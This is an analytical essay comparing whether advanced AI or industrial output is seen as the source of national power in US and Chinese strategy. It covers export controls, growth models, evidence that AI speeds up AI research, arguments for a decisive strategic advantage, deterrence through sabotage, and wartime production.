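# Advanced AI or industrial output as the source of national power in US and Chinese strategy

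## What are the two theories of national power?

The United States and China have competed over technology since the late 2010s, under a truce since October 2025. Analysts often explain each government's conduct by what it believes makes a country powerful. In the AI theory, a lead in advanced artificial intelligence will decide which country is more powerful, while in the industrial theory, manufacturing capacity and control of supply chains will. Chris Miller, who wrote the book *Chip War*, compared the two in a June 2026 Financial Times column, *The China-US tech truce is fragile*. Miller wrote that Washington seems to be betting that AI will greatly increase American power, while Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders are "industrial output-pilled". Miller expected the next year to test which approach is worth more.

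The phrase plays on "AGI-pilled", Silicon Valley slang for believing that AI will keep getting more capable and will transform the economy. The "pill" comes from the film *The Matrix*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but definitions vary. Froman, in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, defines it as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power, and warns that it might not be obvious when AI crosses that threshold. The White House has added to the confusion by calling AI in general "superintelligence", as Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*. "Frontier AI" is a safer term for the most capable models at a given time. Building and running them takes compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips.

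Much of the contest involves export controls, rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad without a government licence. These controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a supply that one country controls and others cannot quickly replace. The United States and its allies have a chokepoint in advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China has one in rare-earth magnets, the strong permanent magnets used in motors, weapons and robots.

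Xi and President Donald Trump reached the truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Both sides cut tariffs and eased controls on chipmaking tools and rare earths. In September 2026 they extended the truce to January 2027, according to UDN's *美中晶片戰 米勒：下個戰場就在AI供應鏈*, a Taiwanese summary of a later column by Miller. Their November summit in Shenzhen did not extend it further, as Miller reports in *The chip war’s next battleground*.

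Miller infers the two beliefs mostly from conduct. The American evidence includes a $9 billion order of AI chips for US spy agencies and White House alarm at Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which led officials to debate regulation they had earlier criticised. On the Chinese side, Miller points to spending that favours advanced manufacturing over AI data centres, and to Xi's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Trump was keen to sell. Miller argues that a leader worried about compute would have taken them. The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government that valued AI but distrusted its supplier might also turn down the H200. Dan Wang, an analyst of Chinese technology, writes in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026) that Beijing intends its AI labs to buy domestic chips.

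### Four claims in each theory

Mint's *America versus China* quotes Trump's version of the AI theory, "Whoever wins AI wins." O'Brien's *"Breakneck" is fantastic* reproduces Xi's version of the industrial theory, that the real economy is "the basis of everything" and China must never deindustrialise. These slogans are hard to test, but each becomes easier to check once it is broken into separate claims about size, timing, mechanism and denial.

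| | AI theory | Industrial theory |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the effect on power? | Advanced AI will raise economic and military strength so far that other advantages count for little | Output and control of supplies outweigh anything a country gains from better AI models |
| How soon does it come? | Within years | It is already at work and builds up over decades |
| How does a lead turn into power? | The leader's AI disables an enemy's command systems, or speeds up research until nobody can catch up | The leader outproduces its rivals in goods and weapons, and can withhold parts they need |
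| Can a rival be denied it? | Yes, by withholding chips | Yes, because lost industries and suppliers take years to replace |

The strong form of the AI theory began outside government. In his annual review, *2025 letter*, Wang traces it to "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a technology sufficient for complete world domination. On this view, an AI past some threshold might improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks or even hours. The state controlling it would then gain a scientific or military lead that nobody could close. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the resulting policy as accelerating AI development at home as much as possible while denying Beijing as many chips as possible.

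Whether that policy makes sense depends heavily on timing. Export controls push Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that domestic products made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025; Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. As Wang points out, people who expect AI to settle the contest within a few years can discount this shift, since the substitutes will come too late to matter. Anyone planning for decades has to count it as a drawback of the controls, one that may outweigh their benefit.

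The claim about denial is harder to defend, because Chinese labs have stayed close. Wang put the American lead in November 2026 at six to nine months. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China at parity in AI models with the "G7+", its label for the advanced economies on the American side. Froman asks what could happen in a gap of about six months to put the winner in a categorically different position. Such a short lead could do that only if capability turned into power very fast, or if the lead kept widening. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly argues that hegemony would require a breakthrough the leader could defend, and reports growing doubt, even among bullish researchers, that one is coming. So AI might matter as much as its advocates think and still not decide which country is stronger, because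 both would have it.

The industrial theory has a different difficulty because it combines two arguments that need different measures. The first is about volume, and holds that a country able to make more ships, drones and machines is stronger. Economists measure this sort of capacity by manufacturing value added, which is the value of factory output minus the cost of inputs. The second is about chokepoints, and concerns what happens when a supply stops, which value added barely reflects. In *Tech War 2.0*, Teer (2025) argues that Beijing shifted the contest that year towards components that add little value but that every industry needs, and so forced Washington to bargain over security controls it had treated as non-negotiable. A country's share of world manufacturing, whether modest or enormous, therefore doesn't show whether it has this kind of leverage.

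High-volume production also depends on having enough customers. In June 2026, Miller thought Beijing had good reason to expect that its exports would keep surging and that Europe, the United States and other markets would not coordinate a response. If those markets did shut out Chinese exports, some of China's capacity would become overcapacity, the ability to make more than buyers will take at prices that cover costs.

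### A bet on deep learning, and a bet on devices

In *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball had earlier drawn a contrast similar to Miller's, but between whole economies rather than governments. Ball, who worked on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, writes that the American economy is "increasingly a highly leveraged bet on deep learning", the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI models. The bet rests on the assumptions that advanced AI is possible in the near term and hugely consequential, and that compute does more to advance AI than better data or cleverer design. AI researchers call this view of compute the bitter lesson.

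Ball finds little of this in China. As Ball reads it, Chinese strategy starts with "embodied" AI: robots, drones, self-driving cars and other hardware that AI controls. Chinese labs stay close behind the leading American labs and release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This weakens export controls, because users anywhere can run the models on their own chips, and it erodes the profit margins of American AI firms. The strategy also involves putting existing models to use now in businesses, especially factories. The hardware and the open models help each other, since a cheap model can control a device whose maker could never have trained one.

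Ball argues that both countries have drifted towards what they already do well. American firms excel at the software, cloud computing and financial engineering needed to sell advanced AI, while China has the mass manufacturing and dense supplier networks needed to make robots. Ball remains optimistic about the American strategy, and thinks people overrate China's fast-following and underrate the hold that American platforms have on their users. But Ball would make robotics a high priority for the investment that Washington extracts from trade deals, and data centres a low one, because data centres already have plenty of money.

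But Ball adds that the strategy belongs mainly to the AI companies and the giant cloud firms, and that the Trump administration has strengthened it only slightly. Chan puts the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. That sum is good evidence of what investors expect, but much weaker evidence of what the US government believes.

Chan agrees that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI than about reaching AGI, but attributes this partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Chan told the committee that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI. A government in China's position might therefore favour factories and small models whatever it privately thought about AI.

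### The lawyerly society and the engineering state

Wang's explanation is about how the two countries are run. Announcing the book *Breakneck*, Wang called China an engineering state, which takes a sledgehammer to physical and social problems alike, and America a lawyerly society, which uses a gavel to block almost everything, good and bad. The engineering label is partly literal, because by 2002 all nine members of the Politburo's standing committee, the top of the Communist Party, had trained as engineers. Wang also sees benefits in America's lawyers, who protect inventions and fortunes, which is one reason entrepreneurs flourish in the United States.

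This contrast differs from Miller's because an engineering state also has advantages in AI, especially its electricity supply. Since 2020, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. It also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none.

For some time Wang thought that China was better placed than the United States in the long run. He thought it lacked compute, but that if it could make good chips or persuade Washington to relax export controls, it would have the edge in nearly everything else: electricity, researchers, and a coordinated effort to use AI across the economy. *2025 letter*, published around the start of 2026, makes much of this argument. In it, Wang expressed scepticism about decisive strategic advantage but not about AI, and urged Americans to "win the AI future" by building power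 stations, reviving manufacturing and spreading the technology.

By November 2026 Wang had changed position. The United States had roughly seven times China's compute capacity, and the gap was widening. Wang now expected Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. Chinese labs faced restrictions from Beijing as well as Washington, and their founders had reason to fear being treated as the state had treated the entrepreneur Jack Ma after 2020. Apart from exports, the wider Chinese economy was weak.

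Wang also mentions a 12 percent fall in China's main share index since January, against a rise of around 10 percent in the United States. But Wang had dismissed that sort of comparison in *2025 letter*. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that took four years to go from having no car business to selling electric cars, was then worth about half as much as AppLovin, an American mobile advertising company, and Wang took this as an indictment of financial valuations. Part of Wang's change of mind may therefore come from using a different measure. The compute gap is a stronger reason, and it matters most if the AI theory is right about timing. Wang has not fully reversed position and still calls China's strengths formidable.

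### The case for adoption

Some analysts disagree with both theories and think national power comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. Scholars of earlier industrial revolutions have developed this idea in detail. Froman asks whether the United States is "racing toward the wrong finish line" while China builds AI into its industry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists others with similar worries, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt with Selina Xu, and retired general Jack Shanahan with Kevin Frazier.

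The evidence that China adopts AI faster than the United States is thin, even though China is usually cited as the model here. CSIS compares three surveys. In one from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones, though slightly more of the American organisations had fully implemented it. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, Greater China and North America were nearly tied, at 56 and 57 percent. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI, against 15.4 percent in China. These surveys count different things, and an organisation that "uses" AI may do so only trivially.

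China's clearest lead is in factory robots, with about 2.03 million in operation in 2024 against about 394,000 in the United States. But a robot count measures automation, and many factory robots repeat fixed motions with little AI, so the figure could also support the industrial theory. Pursuing AI adoption does not clearly distinguish the two governments either, since China's "AI Plus" programme aims at it and Ball calls it a core theme of the American Action Plan.

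Most people don't hold either view absolutely. Xi called AI an "epoch-making" transformation in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion as inseparable parts of one Chinese policy, which is hard to reconcile with Ball's account. Miller doesn't attribute national power to industry alone either. In a December 2026 interview that Teal (2026) introduces in *The Question Jensen Huang Brings Back to Washington*, he said AI chips are central to what will drive national power over the coming decades.

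Some of the advocacy is self-interested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents American technology companies using the story of a race with China to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. Froman calls the Chinese argument that large language models are the wrong path "self-serving", because China is short of the chips needed to build the largest ones. Spending is a somewhat better guide than talk, and each government is paying to fix the weakness that matters under the other side's theory. Washington is pouring money into critical minerals, while Beijing is trying to localise nearly every segment of the chip supply chain.

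## How would a lead in AI become national power?

A better AI model would make a country stronger only through a long chain of events. AI has to raise economic growth, then speed up its own development enough to turn a small lead into a large one. The large lead then has to give the country an advantage that rivals cannot undo. A country could easily get faster growth from AI without gaining such an advantage.

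### Growth and the slowest tasks

Small differences in growth add up if they last. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 5 percent a year while the other grows at 2 percent, the faster one will be about 1.34 times as large as the other after ten years (1.05¹⁰ ÷ 1.02¹⁰) and about 1.79 times as large after twenty. Its government can then pay for more ships and laboratories at the same tax rates. For AI to produce this gap, it would have to add about three percentage points to one country's growth every year without raising the rival's growth.

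In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared that year's Nobel Prize, estimated that AI would add far less, raising productivity by a total of about 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. AI could help with about 20 percent of American work, weighted by value, and Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would find it worth paying for in 23 percent of that portion, or 4.6 percent of all work. Experiments pointed to a 27 percent saving on labour, and because labour is only a little over half the cost of these tasks, the total saving on them was about 14.4 percent.

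Acemoglu then lowered the figure to about 0.53 percent because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks. Higher productivity also attracts investment, so the effect on GDP is larger. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts it at 1.1 to 1.6 percent after ten years. The earlier example of 5 versus 2 percent annual growth requires a 34 percent gain over the same period.

The experiments behind Acemoglu's inputs used writing and customer-service assistants that are now several generations old. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also in 2024, used the same formula with inputs from a wider set of studies and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate. In November 2025 Anthropic applied a similar calculation to 100,000 conversations with its Claude models and got 1.8 points a year. That would cover more than half of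 the three-point gap, but Anthropic sells Claude, and the calculation relied on Claude's estimates of how long each task would take a person.

None of these estimates includes AI's possible effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this omission the biggest flaw in Acemoglu's paper. It gives the fairly mild example that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries with compute-heavy deep learning. American productivity has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1947, so doubling that rate would add about two percentage points.

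Growth can also accelerate without limit in some economic models, if AI replaces the researchers altogether. In one common version, the growth rate of technology is

g = c · Rᵃ / Aᵇ

where A is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much additional research effort helps, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, R grows only about as fast as the number of researchers, which keeps g modest. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explored in 2017 what happens when machines take over. If better technology brings proportionally more AI research, R rises in step with A, and the equation becomes g = c · Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. When a is larger than b, every advance brings the next one sooner. If a exceeds b by 0.3, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 23 percent. If a falls short of b by 0.3, each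 doubling lowers it by 19 percent, and the boom fades. Nobody has measured these exponents well for an economy in which AI does the research, because no such economy has existed.

The main objection is that slow tasks hold back everything that depends on them. Suppose AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly, but people needed as long as before for the rest. The project would go ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI would speed it up more. Many of the slow tasks are physical. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) lists constraints on AI itself, including the number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines, the supply of electricity, capital markets that may have to finance up to $9 trillion of investment in five years, and public opposition. In 2025 local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects, worth $156 billion.

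Believers in the AI theory mostly accept that some tasks will stay slow. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named slow experiments, missing data and human institutions as sources of delay, but still expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Even a ceiling of ten times the normal speed is much higher than the 5-versus-2 example requires. Slow tasks are therefore a strong objection to claims of unlimited growth but a fairly weak one to claims of very fast growth.

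A harder problem for the AI theory is that faster growth adds to a country's relative power only while its rival lacks it. Dan Wang estimated the American lead in models at six to nine months. Suppose AI lifts the leader's growth from 2 to 5 percent, and the follower makes the same jump nine months later. The leader's economy gains about 2 percent relative to the follower's, and then the gap stops widening. The leader would gain more if the follower adopted AI slowly, but that depends little on model quality. So the AI theory depends heavily on whether a lead in AI can widen.

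### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead might widen because the lab with the best model can use it to speed up research and build the next model sooner, and that model speeds up research even more. Even a follower that copies every step with the same delay falls further behind in ability. If it stays six months behind while progress at the frontier doubles in speed, the gap grows to what used to be a year of progress. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people.

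Evidence of faster progress in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, appeared in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

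Small drops in the score go with large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

METR's calculation shows that one American lab, OpenAI, is improving its base models much faster than it used to, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and put two years of ordinary human research into its models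 at once. A lab can clear a backlog like that only once, and the earlier stagnation would make the later slope look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but does not rule it out.

Nor does a sevenfold change in loss mean that AI as a whole is progressing seven times as fast. As Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to reason and write software by trial and reward. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reproduces Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on loss and on Anthropic's index of general capability:

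| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss and very different abilities, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and is weaker than o3. AI therefore progressed rapidly by other means in the years when loss hardly moved, and the contrast with 2026 exaggerates the change. In future, comparing losses could also understate a change. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so loss has an unknown floor above zero, and OpenAI expects small improvements near it to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

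METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence on the causes, from a different company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

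That is the best support so far for the claim that AI compounds, but the result is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

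The blogger nostalgebraist makes a more specific objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar doubling in late 2025. If AI research assistants had caused it, OpenAI might have been expected to speed up a second time, but the public index shows only one jump for each lab. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. METR has access to unpublished data, which is some reason to prefer its interpretation, but not enough to dismiss nostalgebraist's.

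Tasks that AI doesn't speed up also limit the gains inside a lab. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, the answers came from low-effort Slack polls. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, estimates more cautiously that coding agents at least double a researcher's productivity, which follows under standard economic assumptions from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge each day. Large individual gains can still mean a modest gain for the company. If AI made 55 percent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

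Two other measurements suggest that much of the work is still slow. METR had six models compete in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that even the best agents were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, though newer models have since overtaken the strongest entrants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds, from internal OpenAI data, that the length of real tasks the company's AI could reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied.

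Pachocki replies that progress can come suddenly. OpenAI's models produced many mathematical breakthroughs in quick succession once they passed a certain level, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The analogy is imperfect, as Pachocki partly concedes, because deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, and experiments take time and chips. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident that there was none.

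### Can followers copy their way back?

A lead that compounds is still worth little if others can copy it cheaply. Leads between individual models have become short. GPT-4 topped the research group Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Many of the challengers were American, so this is better evidence about competition between companies than between countries, but it does suggest that the ideas behind a leading model don't stay exclusive for long. According to thezvi, Microsoft's MAI-2 base model recently scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own loss test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Rivals can also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation.

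Compute may be less of a barrier to copying than spending on data centres suggests. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Those figures exclude the experiments behind the models and the work of serving users, both of which can use enormous amounts of compute.

The leader can respond by not releasing its best models. According to The Indian Express, three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 account for much of Anthropic's acceleration. A follower cannot distil a model whose answers it never sees, and comparisons of public models would miss this lead. However, secrecy reduces the leader's revenue and keeps the rest of the economy from using the technology, and the expected growth depends on that use.

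The stronger answer is that a copied model still needs chips to run on. Wang puts the American advantage in compute at seven times. If AI does the research, the US could therefore run roughly seven times as many AI researchers of the same quality as China could. In the growth equation above, this makes progress seven times as fast only if the exponent a equals 1. If a is 0.5, because many researchers pursue the same ideas, the US would progress about 2.6 times as fast, which would still widen its lead.

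A country with more chips might also gain more from the same idea. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run, and gives the hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a very large one. Davidson treats such methods as an objection to compounding, since software that improves itself without more compute would lose part of the benefit, but thinks the effect is small. In competition between countries, a follower with fewer chips could copy such a technique perfectly and still gain much less from it.

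### The argument for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the full argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that once AI could do the work of AI researchers, a lab could run many millions of copies and complete a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would then be applied to weapons, robotics and industry. Aschenbrenner compared the outcome to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed a large army with few losses of its own. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, perhaps even against a nuclear power if AI could find submarines or stop missiles. He wanted the United States to secure a comfortable lead partly so that it could slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment.

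Amodei reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies use chip controls and rapid development to get ahead. The coalition would then pressure rivals with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until they found it better to join than to compete. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese lab DeepSeek, Amodei conceded that the lead might be temporary, but thought it could become durable because AI can help to build smarter AI.

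Both arguments make an assumption about timing that the evidence doesn't yet support. Wang's six to nine months is shorter than Aschenbrenner's one to three years. If progress ran at twice its normal speed, six to nine months would bring 12 to 18 months of normal progress, which falls within Aschenbrenner's range only if he is counting years of normal progress. During an explosion of the kind he describes, a few months might be enough. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, they probably would not be, because armies need years to design, buy and learn to use new weapons.

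Nuclear deterrence is an even bigger obstacle. An economy 1.34 times the size of a rival's does not protect a country from that rival's missiles. The leading country would have to find or disable nearly all of them, and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. That confidence would be hard to gain without tests that the rival could see.

Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, objects that the AI race, unlike the Space Race to the Moon, has no finish line, and that nobody in either country knows where AI development ends. He thinks arriving first is probably still an advantage, but calls the Aschenbrenner and Amodei plan "riddled with contestable presumptions". He adds that announcing the plan frightens other countries, and that the world would be much more dangerous if China became frightened enough to believe in AGI.

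An advocate can answer that the leader needs no finish line, only a period in which it is strong enough to impose terms. History offers limited support for this. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it neither stopped the Soviet bomb nor obtained a settlement that would have preserved its monopoly. AI differs from atomic bombs because it helps to design better versions of itself, but that removes only the technical obstacle. The leader's government would still have to threaten a nuclear-armed rival while it held the lead, and American leaders declined to make such threats in the 1940s, when their rival had no nuclear weapons.

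Amodei's priorities have changed since those essays. In 2026 he called on all frontier labs to join a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported and President Trump opposed. A second essay on pacing the frontier, which thezvi describes in *AI #197*, sets out what legislation should contain. If Chinese labs ignored a slowdown, it would use up the lead that he had wanted democracies to build.

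### Would the rival wait?

The case for decisive advantage also assumes that rivals would not try to stop the leading state. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that they would. A state that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence has reason to sabotage the project early, because the rival would either dominate it or lose control of a dangerous machine. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

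Sabotage could begin with spying and escalate to covert interference with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so the attacker wouldn't need AI as advanced as the leader's. The paper recommends that governments make this deterrent more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

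To sabotage a bid for dominance, a rival must know that it has begun. A change in how fast a lab's models improve is easier to miss than a nuclear test. Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of privileged access, and METR still could not say with confidence how much of the acceleration came from AI. A foreign intelligence service would presumably know less, and might attack too late or mistake an ordinary training run for a bid. If the trained model and the people who built it survive, damage to one data centre also only delays the bid.

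Threats to bomb data centres may not be credible either. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat of all-out nuclear war was not credible because carrying it out risked Armageddon. Threats to strike the territory of a nuclear power have the same problem. Defenders of MAIM can reply that covert sabotage avoids much of this risk, and that a few months' delay would be enough when the lead is only a few months. To avoid the stand-off, Ferguson proposes a new détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control.

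How well MAIM deters depends on how decisive the rival believes superintelligence would be. A government convinced that it would decide everything might accept a serious risk of war to stop another country from building it. If Beijing thinks industrial output matters more, it has little reason to attack an American data centre, and Washington could pursue superintelligence in relative safety. China would then be relying on its industrial output to make up for whatever the United States achieved.

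## How does industrial output become national power?

Industrial output can make up for a rival's better technology most directly in a long war, when armies use up weapons and have to replace them. It also helps in peacetime, because factory workers learn skills they can use on the next product, and a country that makes a part nobody else makes can threaten to withhold it.

### Replacing losses

Suppose two armies start with 1,000 tanks each and each loses 200 a month. One country builds 250 a month and its enemy builds 120. After a year the first country has 1,600 tanks and the enemy has 40. In practice the enemy would probably collapse sooner, because an outnumbered force tends to lose more. Better weapons can cancel the advantage, though. If the enemy's tanks destroyed 330 a month instead of 200, both armies would shrink by 80 tanks a month, so a 65 percent improvement in killing power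 would offset a two-to-one disadvantage in production. A believer in the AI theory can accept this arithmetic and argue that AI will supply the improvement.

The Second World War is the usual evidence that production matters, but it supports the claim only from 1942. Harrison (1998) argues in *The economics of World War II* that surprise, speed and skill mattered more than economic size until late 1941 or 1942. Britain, France and their empires had about 1.4 times the GDP of Germany, Italy, Japan and their colonies in 1938, yet France fell in six weeks in 1940. In Harrison's account, the war became one of attrition after the German and Japanese offensives stalled, and the larger economies could absorb mistakes and replace what they lost. Among the great powers, the Allies had 2 times the GDP of the Axis in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944.

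The gap in weapons was even wider. From 1942 to 1944 the Allies made about 2.5 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, three times as many guns, and five times as many tanks and major warships. When its production peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, the United States alone was making almost as many munitions as all its allies and enemies combined, according to Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization*. Joseph Stalin acknowledged this in a toast at the 1943 Tehran conference, saying that "the most important things in this war are machines."

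American factories needed time to reach that level. *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9* notes that converting existing industry would not have been enough, so the government used scarce steel and labour to build new plants even though this reduced current production. The same study attributes much of the American advantage over Germany to planning for a long war. American productivity growth during the war was unimpressive compared with other countries', the study adds, but the United States had started from a higher technological base.

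The war in eastern Europe is a better test of industrial output, because the winner there did not have the larger economy. The Soviet Union and Germany had roughly equal GDPs before the war. By 1942 the invasion had given Germany a substantial lead, yet Soviet factories still made far more weapons. Harrison calls the Soviet Union an exception, a poor country that mobilised as if it were a much richer one. Military potential therefore depends not just on GDP but also on what an economy makes and how readily the state can redirect it. A US study of China's arms industry, *Assessing Systemic Strengths and Vulnerabilities of China's Defense Industrial Base*, classes about half of Chinese manufacturing output as dual-use (both civilian and military). That share is only a rough guide to how many factories could switch to weapons, or how fast.

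The historian Paul Kennedy extended the argument to five centuries in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). He argued that countries' economies grow at different rates, and that military power follows these changes after a delay, because wealth pays for armies and wins long coalition wars. But he didn't think output guaranteed success. A state that spends too much on its armed forces, or takes on more commitments than it can afford, reduces the investment that its future strength depends on. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch".

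Industrial output matters this much only if the war lasts. A war that ended in weeks would depend mostly on the weapons each side already had, and a nuclear war would destroy the factories. The decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner described would also end a war before production mattered much. So part of the difference between the two theories is how long a war between great powers would last.

### From phones to robots

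In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, after ten doublings, or about 1,000 aircraft, an aeroplane would take roughly 11 percent as much labour as the first (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Labour falls because workers get quicker, engineers find faults, and suppliers learn what the factory needs. A new manufacturer has higher costs while it learns from the same mistakes, and it must compete with firms that have already done so.

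Wright's curve describes how the cost of a single product falls as more of it is made. The industrial theory also depends on the skills gained in making one product carrying over to others, and the history of Chinese electronics suggests that they often do. BYD began in Shenzhen in 1995 as a maker of rechargeable batteries and soon supplied phone companies. It bought a small carmaker in 2003 and later became the world's largest maker of electric cars. CATL, the largest maker of car batteries, grew out of a company that made batteries for phones and music players.

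Drones also use the small cameras, motion sensors, satellite positioning and light batteries found in phones. Any company could buy these parts, but DJI, founded in Shenzhen in 2006, was close to the factories that made them and could quickly turn a new design into a cheap product. The American company 3D Robotics, an early leader, gave up on consumer drones in 2016 after DJI cut prices. Humanoid robots now use the same kinds of motors, batteries and sensors as electric cars, and the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Xiaomi are developing both.

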